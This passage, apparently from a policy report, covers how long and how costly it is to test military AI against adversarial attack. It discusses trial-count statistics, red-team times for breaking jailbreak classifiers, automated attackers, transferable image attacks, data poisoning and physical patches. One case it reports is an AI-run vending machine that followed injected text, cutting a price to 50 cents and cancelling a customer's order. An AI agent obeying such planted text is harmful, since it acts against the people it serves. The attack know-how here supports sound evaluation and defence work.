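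Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often an enemy attacks. A strong attack cuts an ordinary model's accuracy to about zero, so on the CIFAR-10 figures the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall if an enemy alters more than about 7 per cent of the pictures. On the ImageNet figures, the threshold is about 16 per cent. A commander might accept the lower accuracy even when attacks are rarer if a few successful deceptions could decide a battle, or refuse it if mistakes on unaltered pictures would kill civilians.

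Each step of adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 74 per cent after more than 10²¹ calculations. They estimated that matching people's performance with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Better algorithms could greatly reduce this, but buying more computers would not be enough.

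Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that accuracy on altered pictures would level off near 90 per cent, however much computing power developers used. People reached about the same limit in a small trial. Some of the altered pictures no longer looked like the original object, so their "correct" labels were now wrong. A pass mark of 100 per cent would therefore be a mistake even for this simple task, and testers should remove such pictures before counting failures.

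### Attacks that still lack a good defence

Adversarial training has mostly improved defence against small changes spread across a whole picture, and it becomes harder to use as models grow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, guarantees and manageable computing demands across the attacks that deployed image-and-text models face.

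Attacks that change only a few pixels, but change them strongly, have received less attention. *Adversarial Frontiers* notes that existing benchmarks did not cover them and offers a set of attacks to fill the gap. Patches and camouflage are harder still, because they can cover a large area and change it as much as the attacker likes.

None of the defences against prompt injection that Nasr and his co-authors tested was dependable either. They also list defences against data poisoning and backdoors that later attacks have broken, so if a backdoor detector finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a model is safe. Where no good defence exists, more testing before fielding will not make a model robust, but it can show commanders which uses to avoid and which of the model's answers they need to check against another sensor or source.

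## How much testing is enough, and how long does it take?

Testers can calculate in advance how many trials they need to show that a recogniser rarely fails by chance. No such calculation exists for failures that an enemy searches for, so testers have to decide how long to search for them before accepting a system. American weapons programmes often last more than a decade, so they have time for months of searching. The Pentagon aims to deliver new AI models within 30 days of release, which leaves time for a search only if testers prepare in advance and automate much of the work.

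### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and testers draw each trial independently from the conditions it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers choose n so that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system passes all of 2,995 trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. At a test range that manages 20 trials a day, this takes 150 days. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand, they would need 1,498 days, or more than four years of daily testing, again without a failure.

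Many good systems would fail such a test. A system that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the rate allowed by the one-in-a-thousand standard, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A system must fail less than once in 28,000 cases to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. A test plan that tolerates one failure would pass more good systems, but it needs about 4,740 trials for the same confidence, which would take 237 days.

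The trials must also vary in the ways real cases do. Twenty passes over the same lorry on the same sunny morning provide little more evidence than one. An army that wants the same assurance separately for desert, forest, snow and town needs four times as many trials as it would for one of them.

The amount of testing needed grows quickly when failures have to be very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. There were then 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the cars' actual death rate to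 within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 400 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Some aircraft software was supposed to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. They showed that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and testers have no other evidence about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours is only about

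t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run perfectly for a year has an even chance of running perfectly for another. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not support a claim of such reliability. A target recogniser doesn't need to be that reliable, but a commander who wants fewer than one wrongful strike in 100,000 suggestions faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

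### Why no trial count bounds an attacker

The formula works only if the trials are representative of future cases. This can be true of a single known disguise, such as a particular camouflage net. Whether the net fools a recogniser depends on the light, the distance and the angle, and testers can sample all of these. If the net fails to fool the recogniser in 59 varied trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the net works less than 5 per cent of the time. At 20 trials a day, that takes three days.

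An enemy, however, can switch from that net to another. The 59 trials provide no evidence about other disguises, and the enemy will choose whichever one works. Testing more disguises helps only if the enemy uses one of those tested.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much repeated attempts help attackers. They tested three language models in 21 scenarios as attackers against AI agents built on three other models. The agent started afresh in each round, but the attacker could use the agent's earlier responses to change its approach. The attackers succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time in the first round and 7.9 to 16.8 per cent of the time over 15 rounds.

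Repetition could account for much of this increase. Even if the attacker learns nothing, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. But whether the increase came from repetition or from the attacker learning, a tester who made one attempt per scenario would have reported an almost perfect system.

A model update can also invalidate earlier results, so the National Academies want testers to evaluate each retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones, which adds work with every update. Changes outside the model can affect results too. On six of their scenarios, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph about the sources of information to the agents' instructions, and successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. A different change might help the attacker, and testers would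 have to test again to find out.

Rerunning old attacks is quick but makes a model look safer than it is. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The researchers first tried a set of attacks that people had written in 2025 on a newer model, GPT-5.6, and none worked. New attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same kind of scenario succeeded in up to 4 per cent of attempts.

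Frequent updates limit ordinary testing too. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, testers have about 60 working days at the range, enough for 1,200 trials. Even if the model passed every trial, testers could conclude only that its failure rate is below one in 400.

### How long red teams take to break a defended model

Since no number of trials is enough, developers often report how many hours skilled people spent trying to break a system. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which uses separate programs called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its red teams look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions.

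In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an early version of their defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, probably about 4,700. None got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this early version also refused many harmless requests.

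A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of four newer systems. One used the same pair of classifiers as the original design but refused fewer requests, and red teams broke it repeatedly.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Universal jailbreaks found | Time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak |
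| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 33 hours on average for a serious flaw |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours for the serious flaw |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. It is probably harder to break, but the count of serious flaws is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Red teams made 198,000 attempts on it, far fewer than on the oldest system in the table. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one.

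Testing hours also indicate only how well a system resists the people who tested it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. 1,736 hours is roughly one person's working year, and a foreign intelligence service could assign dozens of people to attack a system that guards something important.

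The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives shorter times. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. They took more than 7 hours for another system released six months later, for which they had to invent a method. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

The time depends heavily on what the developer chose to protect. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that requests about biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful requests took 10 minutes. A military therefore can't assume that a model with strong protection against bioweapons requests will also resist a sentence planted in a captured document. All these figures are for users trying to misuse a model, so they are only a rough guide to how long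 testing against battlefield deception would take.

Testers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain undiscovered.

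This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find. But officials can use it to decide whether to continue testing, which they can't do with a count of one team's hours. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone, though they made three times as many attempts. A single team could therefore go a long time without finding a new flaw and still have missed many that other teams would find.

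### A timetable for one test campaign

The total testing time depends on the system. The timetable below is for a hypothetical recogniser that labels military vehicles in drone pictures. The search time is based on Anthropic's final red-team exercise and assumes that five people each spend 35 hours a week attacking the system. The length of the physical trials comes from the zero-failure formula. The other times are assumptions.

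| Stage | Work | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Agree what the enemy knows, can change and wants, and set the pass mark | 2 weeks | Assumption |
| Access | Obtain the model, its data, working software and a secure room | 4 weeks | Assumption |
| Attack development | Five people search for ways to fool the model | 10 weeks | 1,736 red-team hours |
| Simulation | Try the best attacks on virtual vehicles and cameras | 2 weeks | Assumption |
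| Physical trials | Test ten disguises 59 times each | 6 weeks | 20 trials a day, five days a week |
| Repair | Retrain the model against the attacks that worked | 4 weeks | Assumption |
| Retest | Repeat the search, simulation and physical trials | 18 weeks | Same as before |

The total is 46 weeks. If the red team finds nothing that needs repair, the campaign ends after 24 weeks. If the army also wants 2,995 ordinary trials of the repaired model, those trials take 30 weeks after the repair and bring the total to 58.

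Access can easily take longer than four weeks. Just getting someone else's software to work can be hard. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers with publicly released code for *AutoAdvExBench*, but could reproduce the defences from only 46. Most of the others still didn't work after a few hours of effort, often because they relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. A supplier can help a military's testers get its software running, but the testers also need clearances and classified data.

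Attack development is the least predictable stage. A red team might fool a vehicle recogniser within a day, or it might fail for all ten weeks and still not know whether a better team would have succeeded. Once the simulation works, running it should be quick. At one trial a second, a computer finishes 2,995 trials in 50 minutes, so checking the simulation against real pictures would take up most of the two weeks.

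The retest has to include a new search, because an attacker would adapt to the repair.

If officials kept records from earlier projects, they could use them to replace the assumed figures. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases of AI, including lessons about testing requirements. The Pentagon has agreed to start doing so. Officials at all the agencies GAO studied said they had difficulty with early testing and continuous evaluation, and with the time traditional purchasing takes.

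The same 46 weeks look very different beside different deadlines.

| Route to fielding | Time | Campaign as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapon programme, to first capability | About 12 years | 7% |
| Programme for an urgent need | Less than 2 years | At least 44% |
| Software programme, to first usable version | 1 year | 88% |
| New commercial AI model | 30 days | More than ten times as long |

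Attack testing that starts early adds little to the schedule for a fighter aircraft or a missile, so it could hardly explain a 12-year wait. When troops need a system urgently, the testing would take up much of the time they can wait. Officials might then shorten it by limiting the system to one region and testing fewer disguises. However they adjust the timetable, a vehicle recogniser that needs physical trials, repair and retesting would take at least 30 days.

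### Fewer people to do the work

A timetable also depends on having qualified testers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

In its June 2026 audit, GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts in the office before the order, 30 afterwards and 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 posts, 106 of them filled. By January, the cyber assessment team, whose skills are probably closest to those of an AI red team, had nine of its ten posts back, while the land warfare team had five of its 19.

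The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reports that some left the oversight list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. On GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, almost six just after, and just under four by January. These ratios exclude contractors, so they understate the loss of capacity.

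The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. This is a judgement rather than a count of missed faults, and it comes from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, but they are also best placed to notice. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, twice as long as the whole access stage in the timetable above. The loss of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

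The officers also worried that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of those programmes. The test office was still analysing its workload and staffing in June 2026.

The Pentagon's division for responsible AI is much smaller. Oliverio reported that only three of its ten posts were filled in February 2026. Its task is to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026. GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Office, which contains the division, address its staffing needs and define how often its coordinating council should meet.

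The department reported 378 uses of AI in the same month that the division had three people. The services and agencies do most of the testing, but human red teams are still far from covering every use. If each use received the 1,736 hours of testing that Anthropic's final system did, the total would be about 656,000 hours, or a year's work for some 400 people. Most uses are unlikely to need that much, and officials could manage with far fewer testers if they reserved long campaigns for dangerous uses. They could also automate some of the work.

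### How far automation shortens the work

Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents could break image defences without help. They gave each agent a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and counted the defence as broken if the agent's altered pictures cut its accuracy to less than half. The collection contained 51 implementations of real research defences and 24 simpler versions written as student exercises.

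The best agent broke 11 of the 51 research defences, or 21 per cent. Running through all 75 defences took between 24 and 56 hours on a computer with one graphics processor, or less than an hour each, and cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A human expert would be much slower and more expensive, but would break far more of them.

Carlini and his co-authors recorded where the best agent got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and calculated a usable slope for 22. A single step along that slope worked as an attack on 13, and a full attack of many steps worked on 11. Most of its failures came before it attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a common programming library, which is a bad sign for militaries that keep software in service for decades.

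Agents had improved by the time the conference version of the study appeared four months later. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that several agents between them broke 37 per cent of the research defences and 87 per cent of the exercises. The best single agent named in the paper broke 30 per cent of the research defences. The agents used models from the first half of 2025, so these scores are a low estimate of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

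In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 known methods of attacking language models as a starting point and let them write and test new ones. The agents' best method succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82 per cent of the time for the best earlier automated method. The agents had developed this method on three unrelated models. Against a safety filter released by OpenAI, they raised the success rate from 48 to 80 per cent.

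The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. They also needed full access to the target model's parameters, which a supplier may refuse to provide. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing any defence. That seems reasonable where testers have the access, because a defence that automated research can break in a few days is not ready for deployment.

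OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks other models without access to their parameters. It can place text in one document or tool response that the target will read, and can try and revise a limited number of versions. Wallace and colleagues trained it by having it compete against many defending models, using about as much computing power as one of the company's largest training runs of this type. In scenarios not used in its training, it found more working attacks on GPT-5.1, an older model, than human red teams had.

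GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A military red team could rehearse the same way on a copy of an intelligence assistant.

Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. Human contestants outperformed automated search as recently as 2025, so the lead has changed quickly, and which does better may depend on the task. GPT-Red also belongs to a company that sells models to the Pentagon, so it cannot replace an independent test.

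Other automated tools show why testers should not rely on just one. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of prompt injections, and its adaptive attacks got through four of them. But when *APEX* (2026), which presents another defence, tried AutoDojo against a different model, the adaptive attacks did little better than the original ones. *APEX* left that result out of its stress tests because the attack had put too little pressure on the defence, but a less careful developer could have presented it as proof of robustness.

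Companies that sell such tools make larger claims. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who all work for Dreadnode, state in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the company's agent cuts red teaming "from weeks to hours", for altered images as well as for language models. Their main example is an attack on Meta's Llama Scout that succeeded about 85 per cent of the time without any code written by people. This shows that the tool saves programming work, but finding attacks on one model is much easier than establishing that none remain against a well-defended one.

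Automation lets testers compare models quickly. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), used several hundred thousand automated prompts to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one that worked on every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,000. It warns that this does not prove the models are safe, since a skilled attacker could do better than its tools. The Pentagon added Grok to its AI portal a month later, though the government version may have different safeguards.

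The dollar cost of a successful attack is a more useful measure of whether a system has been tested enough than the number of trials, because officials can compare it with what an enemy would pay. A cost of $14,000 might deter a lone criminal, but a state would readily spend that much to fool an opponent's targeting system. The cost also falls as attackers get better tools, so a model that passed a test may need another within months, even if nobody has changed it.

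In the invented timetable, automation shortens the search but little else. If agents cut each search from ten weeks to one, the campaign for the vehicle recogniser falls from 46 weeks to 28. Even if the searches took no time, 26 weeks would remain, mostly for access, repair and physical trials, in which drones have to fly over real vehicles in real weather.

A language model that summarises documents doesn't need the simulation or physical trials, so with one-week searches its campaign takes 12 weeks. Testers could do six weeks of this work, agreeing the threat model and arranging access, before the supplier releases the model. The search would then take one week, and a model that passed could reach users well within the Pentagon's 30 days. If the search found a serious flaw, four weeks of repair and another week of searching would bring the total after release to six weeks. Officials would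 then have to miss the deadline, restrict what the model may do or field it with a known weakness.

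## Would enemies attack military AI this way?

Deploying a model with a known weakness is a smaller risk if no enemy is likely to exploit it. Sceptics expect adversarial attacks to be rare in war. They argue that an attacker has to know a lot about the model, that a pattern that works on a computer may fail when the light, range or angle changes, and that smoke, jamming or a plywood decoy costs less. Others reply that a foreign intelligence service has years to steal a model, buy a similar one or probe a system for faults.

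In 2023, the National Academies found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are "unlikely to be practical" against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But later in the same chapter, they warned that such attacks may still succeed, because an enemy can develop them on a more accessible model and then use them on the real target.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a threat contrived if the attacker has an easier or more effective method. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down. An intruder with access to the computers that store a military's images can do far more damage in other ways than by altering a few pixels.

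### From the computer to the field

The main evidence that printed patterns can work from the air comes from two Australian universities. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues designed coloured patterns to hide cars from a detector they knew completely. They printed the patterns on coated paper, placed them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around the cars, and filmed from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone.

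The detector gives each possible car a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the team used 0.5 as the cut-off for a detection. The patterns lowered the average score by 25 to 80 per cent. If a car normally scores 0.9, a 25 per cent cut would lower its score to about 0.67, which is still a detection, while an 80 per cent cut would lower it to about 0.18, which is not. Both extremes came from the same white car, with one roof pattern cutting its score by 80 per cent on a shaded street and another cutting it by only 25 per cent in a sunny car park.

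The test favoured the attackers, who had developed each pattern on pictures of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. They filmed no random patterns for comparison. In their computer tests, random patterns lowered scores by 22 to 51 per cent, so some of the effect in the field may have come simply from covering part of the car.

Hartnett and his co-authors, most of them at RAND, got the opposite result in the Californian desert. They fixed a printed pattern to the roof of a Jeep and had a drone follow the vehicle. The pattern was meant to make the detector report objects that were not there and overlook real ones nearby. In 22 video sequences, the researchers found no frame in which it worked.

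| | Australian test | RAND test |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | One version of YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Main printed pattern | 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roof, or three strips 3.2 metres long around the car | 1.2 by 1.2 metres on the roof |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 metres | Mostly 120 metres |
| Pictures used to design the pattern | The same street or car park | Existing collections of overhead pictures |
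| Result | Confidence fell by 25 to 80 per cent | No effect in any frame |

Size probably explains much of the difference. The RAND team designed one pattern using satellite pictures in which each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide represented something 48 metres across. The printed version was about one-fortieth as wide. If the drone's camera took in a strip of ground 200 metres wide, each of the 1,920 pixels across its image covered about 10 centimetres, and the pattern was about 12 pixels wide. When the team shrank a working digital pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size, the effect disappeared.

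The printed patterns did cause false detections in close-up photographs, and a digital pattern worked when the team pasted it into a picture of the desert. The failure therefore came from the move into the field, not from a faulty design. But Hartnett and colleagues had a small budget. They tried only one method of attack, and for all but one pattern they skipped the step meant to keep it working at different sizes. They believe ordinary camouflage and decoys are simpler and more effective, which is plausible, but they didn't test either.

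Even the digital attacks were better at causing confusion than at hiding vehicles. On the model trained with drone pictures, the smaller pattern cut average precision, from 0.71 to 0.14. Average precision falls when a detector raises false alarms. Average recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. An enemy could use such a pattern to swamp analysts with false alarms, but not to hide its vehicles.

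Bad weather may not protect a detector either. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the Australian method on a computer and added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness. Their best pattern lowered the detector's confidence by 86 per cent without these effects and by 78 per cent with them. That pattern lay on the ground around the car, but patterns on the roof had worked better in the Australian field test. One likely reason is that a pattern on the ground loses its alignment with the car when the camera moves. Woo and Lee reprint the Australian field results but ran no field test of their own.

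Patterned clothing has had similar problems. Siva Kumar and Anderson write in *AI SECURITY* that a brightly coloured sweater, which researchers designed to hide its wearer from programs that detect people, works only in a controlled setting and generally fails against real surveillance.

Field conditions can cause the model to fail, not only the attack. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental Air Force system for detecting missiles that was 90 per cent accurate at first but about 25 per cent accurate in field testing. Its developers had trained it on missiles at an oblique angle, and it failed on vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed it. An enemy who discovered such a gap could exploit it by positioning its missiles differently, without needing a printed pattern.

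### How an attack transfers to an unseen model

An attacker who cannot inspect a model can develop the attack on a substitute. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features. The tank classifier from the beginning shows how good the substitute has to be. An attacker who knew its weights could change all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 in the harmful direction and lower the score by 1.0. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a substitute instead, and they are right for a share *a* of the pixels. Changes to those pixels lower the score, changes to the others raise it, and the net fall is

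1.0 × (2a − 1)

A substitute that is right about half the pixels is useless. To hide the photograph that scores 0.6, the attacker needs one that is right about more than 80 per cent of them. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.03, the score falls three times as far, and a substitute that is right about more than 60 per cent of the pixels is enough. An enemy who paints a vehicle does not need to keep the changes invisible, so a strong pattern can make up for a poor substitute.

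Attacks can transfer very reliably on simple tasks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models on commercial services' answers to their queries. Altered pictures of handwritten digits that fooled the substitutes also fooled MetaMind's service 84 per cent of the time, Google's 89 per cent and Amazon's 96 per cent.

Object detectors are less predictable. Earlier studies cited by Du and colleagues found that attacks designed for the detector YOLOv2 transferred poorly to its successor, YOLOv3, and to Faster R-CNN, the design that RAND used. Attacks designed for Faster R-CNN also did badly against YOLOv2. Yet attacks designed for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN worked well against a third family of detectors. An enemy with the wrong substitute model might therefore paint a whole brigade to no effect, and would have no safe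 way to find out before the battle.

States have several ways to get a better substitute. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests they might buy a commercial service and study it, or steal training data or even a finished model from its developers. Repeated probing is riskier because it may alert the owner. A state could also plant a weakness. In one experiment on malware detection, researchers altered 1 per cent of the training data, and 97 per cent of malicious files carrying their hidden marker then passed as harmless.

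Wreckage is another source of information about an enemy's AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published the make of the onboard computer and other details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to search for targets. Recovering a usable model from a crashed drone is harder than identifying its parts, especially if the developers encrypted the model, but the side that fields the drone cannot assume the enemy will fail.

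The sceptics' argument about missing knowledge is strongest for a recogniser that a military has trained on its own classified imagery, and much weaker for commercial language models. The Pentagon wants to field these models within 30 days of public release, so an enemy may be able to practise on the public version before American troops receive theirs. The military version may have different instructions and safeguards, but attackers don't always need to know how a defence works to beat it. Those who attacked MELON without this knowledge usually succeeded.

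### Attacks on products already in use

In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that a machine-learning model in a commercial product could fail badly. According to Hoffman, the firm's researchers used publicly accessible information to study Cylance's antivirus program and found that the program's model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they added such sequences to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84 per cent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the flaw as a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the problem shortly after hearing of it.

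Skylight's researchers could study the product for as long as they liked and see the result of every attempt. Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, has pointed out that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting past a detector that stops 99 per cent of attacks. The chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent. A hacker can make 500 tries quickly, but a tank crew under a drone gets far fewer. If the drone flies on, the crew does not know whether the paint worked or the operator was looking elsewhere.

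People with no technical training also attack AI products. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a Facebook group that promoted the drug ivermectin and used misspellings and nicknames such as "Moo juice" to get past automated moderation. In 2016 internet users flooded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, with racist messages until it began producing racist messages itself. Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI wrote that "the threat is not hypothetical", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though the commission was referring to attacks on commercial systems. Anyone can use those systems, which makes them easier to attack than a classified recogniser.

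### What GARD and SABER set out to learn

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has run two programmes on these attacks. DARPA (2019) announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), when existing defences protected only against specific attacks their developers had anticipated. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers would also look for a theory of why models are vulnerable and test defences in realistic scenarios instead of relying on simple scores.

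The published results are mostly tools for testing. They include Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks on a defence, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that the RAND team used to design its patterns. GARD researchers also released APRICOT, a collection of pictures for studying how well printed patches work in the real world, and a set of defences that learners can practise breaking. DARPA (2021) presented these resources as a starting point for skilled evaluation. By March 2024 the agency had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's summary of the programme does not report how much any defence improved robust accuracy.

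The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), investigates whether the attacks work against real military systems. DARPA's *SABER* states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Sceptics can fairly quote this, but DARPA concludes that the risks to battlefield systems are largely unknown, not that they are small.

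DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a planned 24-month programme. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the schedule begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then the same exercises with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

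The red team may also tamper with the computing environment a model runs in, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). SABER could help settle the argument about attackers' missing knowledge if the team tried its attacks both with full information about a vehicle and with very little. If the attacks worked nearly as well with very little information, secrecy would offer little protection. The sceptics would be largely right about these vehicles if the attacks worked only with full information. The programme does not cover language models, so it will not settle the question for prompt injection.

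Some of the systems SABER is meant to assess may reach troops before its red team has finished, because they could enter service within one to three years. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, which could keep it at work until 2028.

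### Deception in Ukraine and Iran

Most deception in war does not target a learned model. Jamming blocks or falsifies the signals a weapon uses to navigate or communicate. A good decoy looks like a real target to both people and machines. An attack on a learned model exploits the model's mistakes, often ones a person looking at the same picture would not make.

The war in Ukraine has provided strong evidence that the older methods work. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, was 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. Neither case required an attack on a learned model. Both support the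 sceptics' claim that an enemy has cheaper options, but Excalibur also shows how quickly an enemy adapts when it has a reason to.

Russia's use of car tyres is harder to classify. In 2023 satellite pictures showed tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. If that was Russia's purpose, the tyres were adversarial inputs, made at almost no cost and without knowledge of a particular model. But they may have been meant to confuse missiles that find their targets by comparing a camera image with a stored picture, which does not require a learned model.

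The tyres weaken sceptics' distinction between sophisticated attacks and simple tricks. An enemy can test dozens of simple changes to a vehicle's outline on any detector it can download and keep the ones that work. Red teams that search only for finely calculated patterns could miss these changes.

A pattern that fools only the model would still have some advantages over smoke or a net. Smoke reveals that something is there and can blind the crew that uses it, and a net has to come off before a vehicle can move freely. A painted pattern avoids these problems and, once designed, is cheap to copy onto every vehicle. But it fails if an analyst looks at the original picture or if the system also uses radar or heat sensors. Such patterns would therefore be most useful to an enemy against drones that rely on a single camera and choose targets without human review.

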